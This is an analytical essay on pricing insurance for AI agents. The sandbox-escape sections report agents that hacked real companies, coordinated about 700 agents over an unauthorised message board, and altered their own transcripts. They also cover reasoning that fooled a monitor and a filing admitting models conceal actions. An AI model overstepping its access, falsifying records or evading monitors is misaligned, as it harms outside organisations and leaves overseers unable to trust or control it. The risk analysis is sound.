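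The insurer may still have to set the new price before the most relevant test appears. OpenAI published its largely favourable comparison of Astra and Sol on 3 September 2026, and AISI's *Blog* dates the less favourable one to 28 September. An insurer that lowered the security firm's premium on 3 September would have charged less for 25 days for what later looked like a higher risk. It would have done better to keep the old price, or add a temporary charge, until someone had tested the new model on the kind of work the customer does.

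## The agent intrusions of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into the systems of real organisations. Most of these tests were supposed to have no outside connection, though AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access in its July runs. An insurer needs to know whether an inspector could have found the fault behind each intrusion by checking the settings beforehand. Inspection could prevent the next intrusion if a setting was wrong, but if the agent got past a correct setting, the inspector would have approved a control that was about to fail.

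### The open connection in Irregular's tests

Irregular, an Israeli start-up, builds hacking exercises that AI developers use to measure their models' abilities. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude was told it had no internet access. Neither company knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

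Three Claude models then attacked real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then gained access to a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped after concluding that the company was real. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed the intrusions.

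Anthropic later found a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a group of runs that also had internet access, so the company widened the search to 481 million. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that an early model in these tests obtained administrator access and an individual's personal information.

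An inspector could have found the open connection in minutes by trying to load an outside website from the test machine. Anthropic lists a check of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the intrusions. It relied instead on a mistaken understanding with Irregular, much as Travelers relied on the form that ICS signed. The fault went unnoticed for about six months, from the earliest known intrusion in January until Anthropic found it on 23 July.

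According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Google's Gemini similarly entered three companies' systems in May during Irregular's tests, and one of the companies again shared its name with a fictional target. Google says the model stopped each time. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds that Google saw no misalignment in this and no need to tell the public, because the companies had suffered no harm.

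Irregular confirmed on 18 September that the Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta breaches in its tests were part of the same issue. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular had told the developers in late July, but they disclosed the breaches separately, with Google last. One competent inspection at Irregular might have protected all four developers, though someone counting the announcements would see four separate failures.

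Once the connection was open, the damage depended on which model was using it. Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcripts with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that its target was real was unambiguous. The research model stopped, possibly by luck, since it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

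These reruns helped change Anthropic's diagnosis. In July it had called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model. It now says that the models were misaligned in two ways: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm. It still believes that a properly closed connection would have prevented all four incidents. Both causes were necessary, which makes an insurance exclusion for faults in the developer's model hard to apply. An adjuster who relied on the July account might have paid a claim that the later account would have given grounds to refuse.

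### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had tested and validated the sandbox around them. The agents got past it by exploiting previously unknown software flaws.

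About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board they had set up without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They assumed it would check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

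The day before, an inspector who compared the sandbox with its description would probably have approved it. The inspector would probably also have approved the repair OpenAI made in early July, after an outage, when it removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service that the agents had been misusing. OpenAI's timeline lists both the rebuilt service and the agents' renewed internet access under 8 July.

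The inspector could still have found other weaknesses. OpenAI had not switched on the safety filters and automated reviewers it uses for customers, and its monitoring of the models' written reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident, and METR did not check OpenAI's claims. But it suggests that an inspection could have shortened the intrusion or prevented its worst part, even if the inspector could not have found the unknown flaws.

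A team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. Knight Capital made a similar mistake when it treated its October 2011 loss as one system's problem. An insurer that asked OpenAI for every recent case of an agent leaving its sandbox, and what the company changed afterwards, would have had another reason to doubt the isolation.

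METR also found that the agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained false entries that showed a different command from the one that ran. METR describes the changes as small, but an insurer that drew 20 of those transcripts at random would have about a 77 percent chance of getting at least one with a false entry. This is a practical reason to insist on tamper protection, which AIUC-1 leaves optional, and to keep a second record on a system the agent cannot reach.

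METR's report is the best outside evidence on the case, but it covers little of what happened before or after the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says so. It took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

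### Wrong settings and defeated controls

Two other intrusions are harder to classify because the reports on them don't identify the control that failed. Engadget reports that in May OpenAI's agents broke into RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns Of 'Unknown Legal Risks' From Rogue AI Agents* mentions that OpenAI has also disclosed a breach of an Australian health data portal.

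| Intrusion | Did a setting fail or did the agent get past it? | What an inspector could have found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four incidents | A setting was wrong | The open internet connection |
| Google, three companies | A setting was wrong | The open internet connection |
| Meta, in Irregular's tests | A setting was wrong, on Irregular's account | The open internet connection |
| OpenAI, in Irregular's tests | A setting was wrong, on Irregular's account | The open internet connection |
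| OpenAI, Hugging Face | The isolation was as described and the agents got past it | Missing monitoring and earlier warnings, but not the unknown flaws |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| OpenAI, Australian health data portal | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The first four rows of the table share one cause, so the table contains only one wrong setting and one defeated control. That is too little evidence to conclude that inspection catches four in five intrusions whose cause is known. The table also covers only intrusions that companies have made public, and Google at first saw no reason to publish its own. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and to have outsiders investigate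 the worst. If they did, an insurer could count causes instead of relying on publicized incidents.

Kok Tin Gan, who runs a cybersecurity firm, said in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that safety increasingly depends on governing what authority agents have and "which actions require approval". That fairly describes what went wrong at Irregular, where the agents had a connection that nobody meant to give them. It fits the Hugging Face case less well, because OpenAI had withheld internet access and the agents obtained it anyway.

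### What a defeated control does to the loss formula

In the loss formula, *f* is the share of attempts that the controls miss. The wrong setting left the connection open, so the network stopped nothing and *f* was 1 at that barrier. Closing the connection would have lowered *f* for every model that couldn't break through a closed one. At Hugging Face the connection was supposedly closed already, and *f* depended on how good the agents were at finding flaws.

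The formula is still correct when that happens, but an insurer can no longer estimate *f* once and reuse it. In the invented company from earlier, the agent makes ten harmful attempts a year and the controls miss two. Suppose eight of the ten are careless, such as a single request to a blocked website, and the controls stop all of them. The other two are persistent, meaning the agent looks for another route after the first refusal, and both succeed. The company then switches to a better-behaved model that makes only five attempts, but four are persistent and succeed.

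| Invented model | Careless attempts, all stopped | Persistent attempts, all successful | *f* | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 8 | 2 | 0.2 | $100,000 |
| New | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | $200,000 |

The new model makes half as many attempts but causes twice the loss. An insurer that knew attempts had halved, and assumed the controls would still miss one in five, would have expected a loss of $50,000.

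Among real models, the rate of harmful attempts, *a*, has moved in both directions. When Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30 percent. OpenAI found the opposite trend within one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. As training went on, agents more often probed the systems around them and communicated without permission. The worst case for an insurer is a new model that attempts harm more often and succeeds more often. If *a* doubles and *f* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the invented company's expected loss rises sixfold to $600,000.

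A single tendency can also make an attack both more likely and harder to detect. Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly explained away signs that its targets were real, which made an attack more likely. Anthropic later ran a new monitor, which checks a model's reasoning for reckless behaviour, over the same transcript. It would have missed the incident because it accepted the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's live blocking monitors, however, caught this behaviour reliably. An underwriter should therefore ask whether a monitor judges what the agent does or relies on the agent's explanation.

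Communication between agents makes *f* even less stable. Suppose 700 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past a barrier. If they work separately, an average of 0.7 agents will get through. If the first to succeed tells the others and they all follow, there is about a 50 percent chance that all 700 get through. Otherwise none do, so the average is about 350. The expected number of break-ins is 500 times higher, although each agent is only as capable as before. An inspector should check whether agents that are supposed to work separately share any storage or service through which they could leave messages.

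This limits what an insurer can learn from a control's past record. If a barrier has stopped all 3,000 attempts by last year's model, the insurer can be 95 percent confident that that model gets past it less than once in 1,000 attempts. The figure is almost no guide to how the barrier will hold against a new model that can find flaws the old one couldn't. After a change of model, the insurer should treat the barrier as untested until someone has let the new model attack a safe copy of it. That test may also miss a rare success, but it measures the new model.

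### Anthropic's share-offering disclosure

Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in the registration statement for its initial public offering, which it filed with the SEC on 26 October 2026. It disclosed that models had been observed "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions", according to Bloomberg Law, and granting themselves permissions. This matters to an insurer that relies on an access list, because the list records the permissions that the customer gave the agent, and a model that obtains others has a wider scope than the list shows.

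IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic also admitted in the filing that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external deployment, and that more capable models have become better at getting around oversight, including by concealing what they are doing. The second admission supports the idea that *f* rises with capability.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes finance professor Jay Ritter as saying that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. Investors may sue over a danger that the company left out. The statements in Anthropic's prospectus about what models might do are therefore weak evidence that the models will do it. Its statement about what people have already observed is stronger evidence, but the quoted passage gives no rate, so an insurer can't put it into the formula.

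Anthropic also warns in the filing that its contractual limits on liability may not hold up when a claim involves an agent's autonomous actions, according to NDTV Profit, and that it is uncertain whether those actions legally bind the customer who deployed the agent. Neither a deployer nor its insurer can assume that it will recover its losses from the developer. Some insurers already limit their exposure to new models through policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law. This wording protects the insurer if a more capable model replaces the declared one, but a customer could lose its cover if the developer retires the old model.

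### Whether the intrusions matter to an ordinary firm

The developers had told these agents to hack, sometimes in tasks with no known solution, and had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. Few businesses would ask this of an agent. A customer-service agent, for example, looks up orders and issues refunds. Anthropic considers such intrusions unlikely in ordinary use. OpenAI measured how often a model was inclined to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

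Firms can buy some of the models involved. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, took part in the Hugging Face incident and copied some private test data into a public collection. Anthropic acknowledges that its "production models took harmful actions against real systems". An internal OpenAI model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI never intended to release it, though it was comparable in scale to Sol. Developers will presumably sell models with similar abilities later, but they may first train out some of the bad behaviour, as Anthropic seems to have partly done with Mythos 5.1.

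The customer's safeguards may also be weaker than those the developer measured. A firm that builds its own agent on OpenAI's paid interface writes its own instructions and software, so it can't assume it will get ChatGPT's 100-fold reduction. Anthropic says the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and that the automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. But a filter designed to detect hacking can't be expected to stop an agent from using a valid password to delete the wrong customer's records.

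Besides the hacking instructions, getting stuck on a task was also a trigger. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. This ratio exaggerates the effect of being stuck, because difficult tasks also run for longer, which gives agents more time to find the board. Ordinary agents get stuck too, as the one at PocketOS did before it deleted the database.

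A rough calculation shows how much depends on the safeguards. Suppose a firm's agent performs 100,000 tasks a year and gets stuck on one in 1,000. Suppose also that without safeguards it does something harmful in 30 percent of those cases, about the rate Anthropic measured for its newer models in the simulated incident. The agent would then make 30 harmful attempts a year. A 100-fold reduction would leave about one every three years, and a tenfold reduction would leave three a year. The 30 percent rate is almost certainly too high for refunds and deliveries, since it comes from a hacking exercise designed to provoke the behaviour. But the tenfold difference between the two results doesn't depend on that rate, so an underwriter should ask which of the developer's safeguards are running in the customer's deployment.

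The answer also matters more for some agents than for others. A refund agent behind a $200 cap has few ways to look for a flaw, however clever its model is. A coding agent that can write and run its own programs inside a company's network has far more. An insurer could reasonably accept the refund agent's test results for a full policy year but require new tests of the coding agent's barriers every time the model changes.

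## Pricing cover from agent logs

An insurer can also set a premium from the record of what an agent has done. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* calls its version of this trace-economic underwriting. A trace is the part of a log that covers one task, and the method turns each trace into an expected loss in dollars. Settled claims about agents are still scarce, so the method estimates losses with written rules that a customer or claims adjuster can read and dispute.

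The method prices one task for one customer, which the researchers call an episode. They chose a unit this small because the same model running the same command can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous at a bank.

### From a logged action to an estimated loss

The software sorts each logged action into a class, such as read, write, message, payment or delete, and scores how hard it would be to undo. Reading a file scores 0, sending an email 0.8 and permanently deleting something 1. The software also scores how much the action could affect, how uncertain the agent's choice was, when in the task it came, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused any harm. For coding work, the scores combine like this:

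Action score = irreversibility × (0.35 × reach + 0.25 × uncertainty + 0.15 × timing + 0.25 × attribution)

An action that changes nothing therefore scores zero, whatever its other qualities.

In the paper's worked example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then converts a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions only read or test, and score zero. Editing the program scores 0.08. Converting the database, which overwrites live records without a trial run, scores 0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.62.

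The score for the whole task is 60 percent of the average action score plus 40 percent of the worst, which comes to 0.29. A standard curve converts that into a 22.1 percent chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The full method then subtracts the deductible (the part of a loss the customer bears), applies the policy limit, and reduces the figure if the log gives weak evidence of cause.

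The premium adds a charge for very bad outcomes:

Premium = 1.05 × expected loss + 0.3 × average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases + $50

The paper puts the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases at about $18,300 and the premium at $12,324. That average looks too low. If the task fails 22 percent of the time and a failure costs $29,200 on average, the worst 5 percent of cases are all failures and must average at least $29,200. The premium would then be at least $15,600.

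An insurer would use completed traces like this one to price cover for similar work in future. The same scores can trigger a review during a live task.

### How controls change the price

The paper proposes stopping the agent for review when the estimated chance of failure exceeds 15 percent and the next action is hard to undo. In the example, that happens just before the agent converts the database. But the example measures the worst part of the task by its single worst action, while the paper's general method averages the worst fifth of actions. That average would lower the estimate to about 13 percent, so the agent would proceed without a review.

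A review is worth paying for if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. The paper assumes that reviewing a coding task costs $80. A reviewer who caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, would still reduce the expected loss here by about $880.

A backup could reduce the expected loss more. The paper assigns an irreversibility score of 0.20 to a database change that staff can reverse. Using that score instead of 0.90 cuts the chance of failure to 7 percent and the expected loss to about $2,040. The log shows that the agent changed the database, but an inspector has to confirm that the backup works before the insurer uses the lower score.

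### The reported cross-subsidy

The paper compares its log-based prices with one flat price for every task that uses the same AI product. On 25,000 simulated tasks, the flat price differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average, and the log-based price by $569. Under the flat price, customers with low-risk work overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000.

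The subsidy follows from the paper's assumptions. This table shows the expected loss for four equally common kinds of work, calculated by multiplying the paper's assumed chance of a loss by its assumed average loss. The flat price is the average of the four expected losses, about $19,900.

| Simulated work | Chance of a loss | Average loss | Expected loss | Overpayment at the flat price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
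| Documents | 7% | $4,100 | $290 | $19,600 |
| Web and customer support | 10% | $13,400 | $1,340 | $18,600 |
| Coding | 12% | $24,300 | $2,920 | $17,000 |
| Financial | 15% | $501,000 | $75,150 | –$55,200 |

The subsidy comes almost entirely from the assumption that a financial failure costs half a million dollars. An insurer could remove most of the subsidy without reading any logs, by charging a separate price for each kind of work. Logs help distinguish between customers who do the same kind of work.

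The simulation can't show how well traces predict failure, because it gave each task a hidden failure rate and generated the trace from that rate with a little random noise. The trace was therefore bound to be informative. Real traces were much less so. On 5,000 real coding tasks, the method ranked a failed task above a successful one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the whole-task score alone and 50 percent for guessing. According to the paper, the method then applies only a simple two-number adjustment to that score, which can't improve a ranking, so the source of the extra accuracy is unclear.

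The researchers also applied their method to 1,000 real coding traces, but nobody had filed claims, so they used their own rules to assign dollar losses. Reviewing 18.8 percent of these tasks cut the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent. Reviewing every deletion, database change and financial action instead required more reviews and left larger losses. This supports using expected loss to choose which tasks to review, but the size of the reduction is weak evidence because related rules set the losses and selected the tasks.

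An expert accepted 295 of 300 proposed labels unchanged, but saw each proposed answer before judging it, which can cause automation bias. Only 54 percent of the explanations for a loss were rated a full "yes", and the rest were rated "partial".

The simulated insurer also struggled to stay solvent. With the example's weight of 0.3 on bad outcomes, premiums covered claims and administration in only 24 percent of simulated portfolios. Raising the weight to 1 increased that to 80 percent, but the example's premium would then be about $25,200 to protect $29,200, even with the paper's low worst-case figure. Few customers would pay that, so the insurer would need lower limits, reinsurance or better controls. Accurate prices don't prevent losses by themselves. In the paper, log-based pricing without reviews left the worst losses unchanged.

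### Why the job has to be narrow

The method is meant only for agents with a defined job, such as translation, compliance review, coding or audits. The job must have fixed tasks, limited permissions and comparable past traces. The method excludes open-ended exploration, agents that improve themselves, and agents that create new goals during deployment.

They argue mathematically that the number of past tasks an insurer needs grows in proportion to the number of features it must track, such as combinations of tools and actions. All else being equal, an agent with 1,000 relevant features needs 100 times as many past tasks as one with ten. Software could compress the 1,000 features into ten, but then an adjuster could not explain why a customer's task fell into an expensive category, and the customer could not tell which activities the policy covered. Restricting an agent's permissions therefore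 makes it easier to price as well as less dangerous.

### The premium formula in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*

Trout and colleagues price a customer's whole AI system instead of each task:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 – profit margin)

Insurers can calculate expected loss by multiplying severity, probability and exposure. Severity is the cost of a typical incident, which they can estimate from red teaming and past incidents, including similar ones caused by people. Probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use, which they can estimate from performance tests. Exposure is the amount of use.

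The next three factors adjust it. System specifications cover the agent's design and safeguards, the sector factor raises the price for work such as finance, and the accumulation loading adds a charge for accumulation risk. Dividing by one minus the profit margin then adds the insurer's profit.

The invented company from earlier has an expected loss of $100,000 a year on 100,000 tasks. Suppose the insurer takes off 25 percent for the company's safeguards, then adds 50 percent for its sector and 40 percent for accumulation. With a 10 percent profit margin, the premium is $100,000 × 0.75 × 1.5 × 1.4 ÷ 0.9 = $175,000.

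The 25 percent discount matches the most that cyber insurers routinely offer for excellent security, according to Trout and colleagues, and nuclear insurers have offered up to about 40 percent. If testers measured the probability with a safeguard switched on, the expected loss already includes its benefit, and a discount would count it twice. The accumulation loading is the least certain number in the formula because traditional insurance statistics are of little use in estimating it.

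Insurers usually estimate exposure from a company's size or revenue. Suppose two firms have the same revenue and use the same agent, but one runs 1,000 tasks a year and the other runs 100,000. At the invented company's rate of $1 per task, their expected annual losses are $1,000 and $100,000, yet an insurer that priced by revenue would charge them the same. Trout and colleagues want insurers to measure use directly, much as some motor insurers collect data from vehicles.

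Trout and colleagues propose that model providers and cloud companies supply the data, since both already hold much of it. The data could include the number of requests, the model version, the tools the agent calls, how often the agent reaches its rate limits, whether the provider's filters are on, and how often they block a request. It could also show whether human review points are triggering as designed, or whether a support chatbot has begun to give financial advice. They expect frequent audits to come first and this kind of monitoring later, with audits continuing for high-risk uses.

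A provider's data would still be incomplete. The provider can see that a model requested a refund, but may not see whether the payment system issued it. Some failures are also hard to spot in usage data, because an agent can seem to work normally while producing plausible wrong answers.

### Logs as evidence in a claim

Diana Kelley, the head of security at Noma Security, told Hurley (2025), in *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks*, that insurers will probably want a record of the inputs an agent received, the tools it used and the outputs it produced. Her company sells security for AI agents, so it would benefit from such a requirement. An adjuster would need more than those three things to settle a disputed claim:

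| Question | Record that helps to answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Each tool call, with its time, inputs and result |
| Was it allowed to? | Permissions, limits and approvals in force at that moment |
| What had it read? | Instructions, requests, and copies of the files and web pages it used |
| Which model was running? | Exact version and settings |
| What did the customer lose? | Records from the payment system or database, and repair bills |

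The copies of web pages matter because an outsider can plant instructions on a page and remove them before anyone investigates. Without the copies, the log would record that the agent visited the page but not what it read there.

The customer usually stores the log and could alter it to get a claim paid. An agent with access to the storage could also change it, as OpenAI's agents changed some of their transcripts. The company that supplied the agent might want to hide its own mistake, and a model provider could be sued over what its records show. A digital signature doesn't help if the original entry was false, so the best protection is for separate organisations to keep their own records. If the customer's log shows a payment of $900 and the bank's record shows $9,000, the adjuster knows that one of them is wrong.

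### What a clean history leaves out

A log shows only how an agent behaved in the situations it met, so it is partial evidence of the agent's disposition. Suppose an insurer thinks a model is equally likely to be a good one, which causes a loss once in a million tasks, or a bad one, which causes a loss once in 50,000. After 20,000 tasks without a loss, the chance that the model is bad falls only from 50 to 41 percent, which is too small a change to justify a large discount.

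Combining logs from many customers gives the insurer more losses to learn from. If 100 customers with similar work each ran the bad model for 20,000 tasks, the insurer would expect about 40 losses among them. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared incident database, which would make rare failures easier to find. But if the developer replaces the model, the insurer needs new evidence of how often the new one fails, even with two million tasks already logged. The insurer can still use the old logs to learn what kinds of work each customer does.

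### Faults that reach many customers

A premium that is right on average can still bankrupt an insurer if many customers have large losses in the same year. Suppose 1,000 companies like the invented one use the same model. In nine years out of ten, each has an expected loss of $100,000. In the tenth, a bad update raises it to $500,000 for all of them. Suppose also that the insurer has no other costs and charges each company the long-run average of $140,000 a year. It gains $40 million in an ordinary year and loses $360 million in a bad one. If the bad year comes first, it needs $360 million from somewhere else, or $3.6 billion if it has 10,000 customers.

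*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proves the general point that selling more policies averages out separate accidents but has no effect on the variation from a shared cause. Careful configuration reduces each customer's loss without making the losses independent.

A bad update is a realistic possibility. In 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o to make it more agreeable and withdrew the change a week later, after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. Trout and colleagues also list risks from shared cloud companies, popular software tools, attacks that work on many models, and court rulings that expand everyone's liability. Agents from different companies could also trigger a chain reaction, as trading programs have done in sudden market crashes.

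Developers reduce the danger by offering several families of models with different weaknesses, and most companies that build AI applications reduce it further by keeping a backup from another provider. A backup helps most during an outage, because everyone notices when a model stops responding. If the model keeps responding but gives bad refund advice, the company may not know to switch.

Insurers currently manage this risk with low policy limits and exclusions. Excluding faults in the upstream model, which the customer rents from a developer, protects the insurer, as Trout and colleagues intend, but leaves the customer uninsured against a risk it can't control by changing its settings. The customer may not recover much from its suppliers either. Jesús Santos, a co-founder of the start-up Harbor, says in Exame's *Startup capta US$ 10 milhões para monitorar agentes de IA e criar seguro contra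 falhas* (2026) that outside companies that build agents commonly limit their liability to 12 months of contract fees. If the contract costs $60,000 a year and the agent causes a $1 million loss, the customer could have to bear $940,000 of it.

An insurer also needs evidence to apply the exclusion. Suppose a travel company's chatbot promises a refund that company policy forbids. If the log shows that the software gave the model an old policy, the mistake is the company's. If the model had the correct policy, the adjuster could send the same material to the model without the company's software and see whether it makes the same mistake. A model's answers vary, so one attempt proves little. If the model misstates the policy in 30 of 100 attempts, the model is a likely cause. If it never does, the adjuster should look more closely at the company's instructions and software.

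The adjuster needs the log to recreate the request, and the test may still be impossible if the developer has retired the model. Some losses, like the deletion at PocketOS, happen only when both the model and the customer make a mistake, so a policy should state who pays when both contributed.

### What policies now say

The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers can add them to commercial general liability policies, which cover a business when it injures other people or damages their property. Trout and colleagues report that W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own AI exclusions. The standard wording defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, so it doesn't distinguish a program that drafts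 emails from an agent that moves money.

National Law Review also describes "Absolute" AI exclusions in some policies covering company directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. A business with several kinds of insurance could therefore have none that covers its agent.

Specialist policies fill part of the gap. Cowbell's planned policy for small and medium-sized businesses may pay for misdirected transactions, the cost of correcting bad outputs, and runaway charges for using a model. It may also cover "LLMjacking", in which criminals use a company's access to a model and leave it with the bill. A spending cap is a simple way to limit losses from runaway charges and LLMjacking, and an inspector can test it.

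Some insurers cover only a model named in the policy. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* similarly proposes that policies specify whether cover continues under a new version of the model, and that a major upgrade lead to a new assessment or premium. A sensible policy of this kind would keep the customer covered for a short period after the developer retires the named model.

The policy also has to define when repeated mistakes count as one loss. Suppose a chatbot makes the same false promise to 500 customers, each promise costs $800, and the deductible is $2,000. If each promise is a separate loss, the insurer pays nothing. If all 500 are one loss, it pays $398,000. The insurer can use logs to check whether the promises came from the same faulty document, but the policy must specify whether that makes them one loss.

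### Harbor and continuous monitoring

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that announced $10 million in funding in October 2026, offers to combine monitoring, control and insurance. According to Santos, a customer gives Harbor access to its agent's design, permissions and past decisions. Harbor estimates how often the agent fails and what each failure could cost, then sets a price. It measures the agent again and adjusts the price whenever the model, tools or data change.

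Harbor also says it can check an action before it happens. In Santos's hypothetical example, a bank requires a person to approve refunds above $5,000, so when the agent tries to refund $7,200, Harbor stops the payment and sends the case to staff. An inspector could test that rule with a single request. When no rule applies, Harbor compares the action with the usual behaviour of that agent and similar ones, and may ask a person to decide. This comparison could catch problems nobody anticipated, but an insurer would need to know its error rates, as with any filter that depends on judgement.

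Santos says the insurance still pays if Harbor's controls fail. He also says that partner insurers carry the financial risk, but the summary of Hinton's article about Harbor describes the company as putting "its own money" behind whatever risk remains. Harbor would have a stronger reason to price and block accurately if it paid claims itself. Santos didn't tell Exame the insurers' names or the prices, limits or exclusions of the cover. He also didn't confirm how many paying customers Harbor has in Latin America, where he says it is negotiating with three of the five largest banks.

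Cyber insurance provides some indirect evidence that closer supervision helps. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which losses rose by about 70 percent over four years among insured companies, compared with about 250 percent across the economy. They also note that the gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quartiles of large American cyber insurers grew from 53 to 74 percentage points between 2019 and 2020, as ransomware spread. Careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance, and some insurers may choose better customers, so neither figure isolates the effect of monitoring. Harbor could provide better evidence by publishing how many harmful actions it blocked and missed and how many legitimate ones it stopped, and by having an outside auditor check the counts against customers' payment records.
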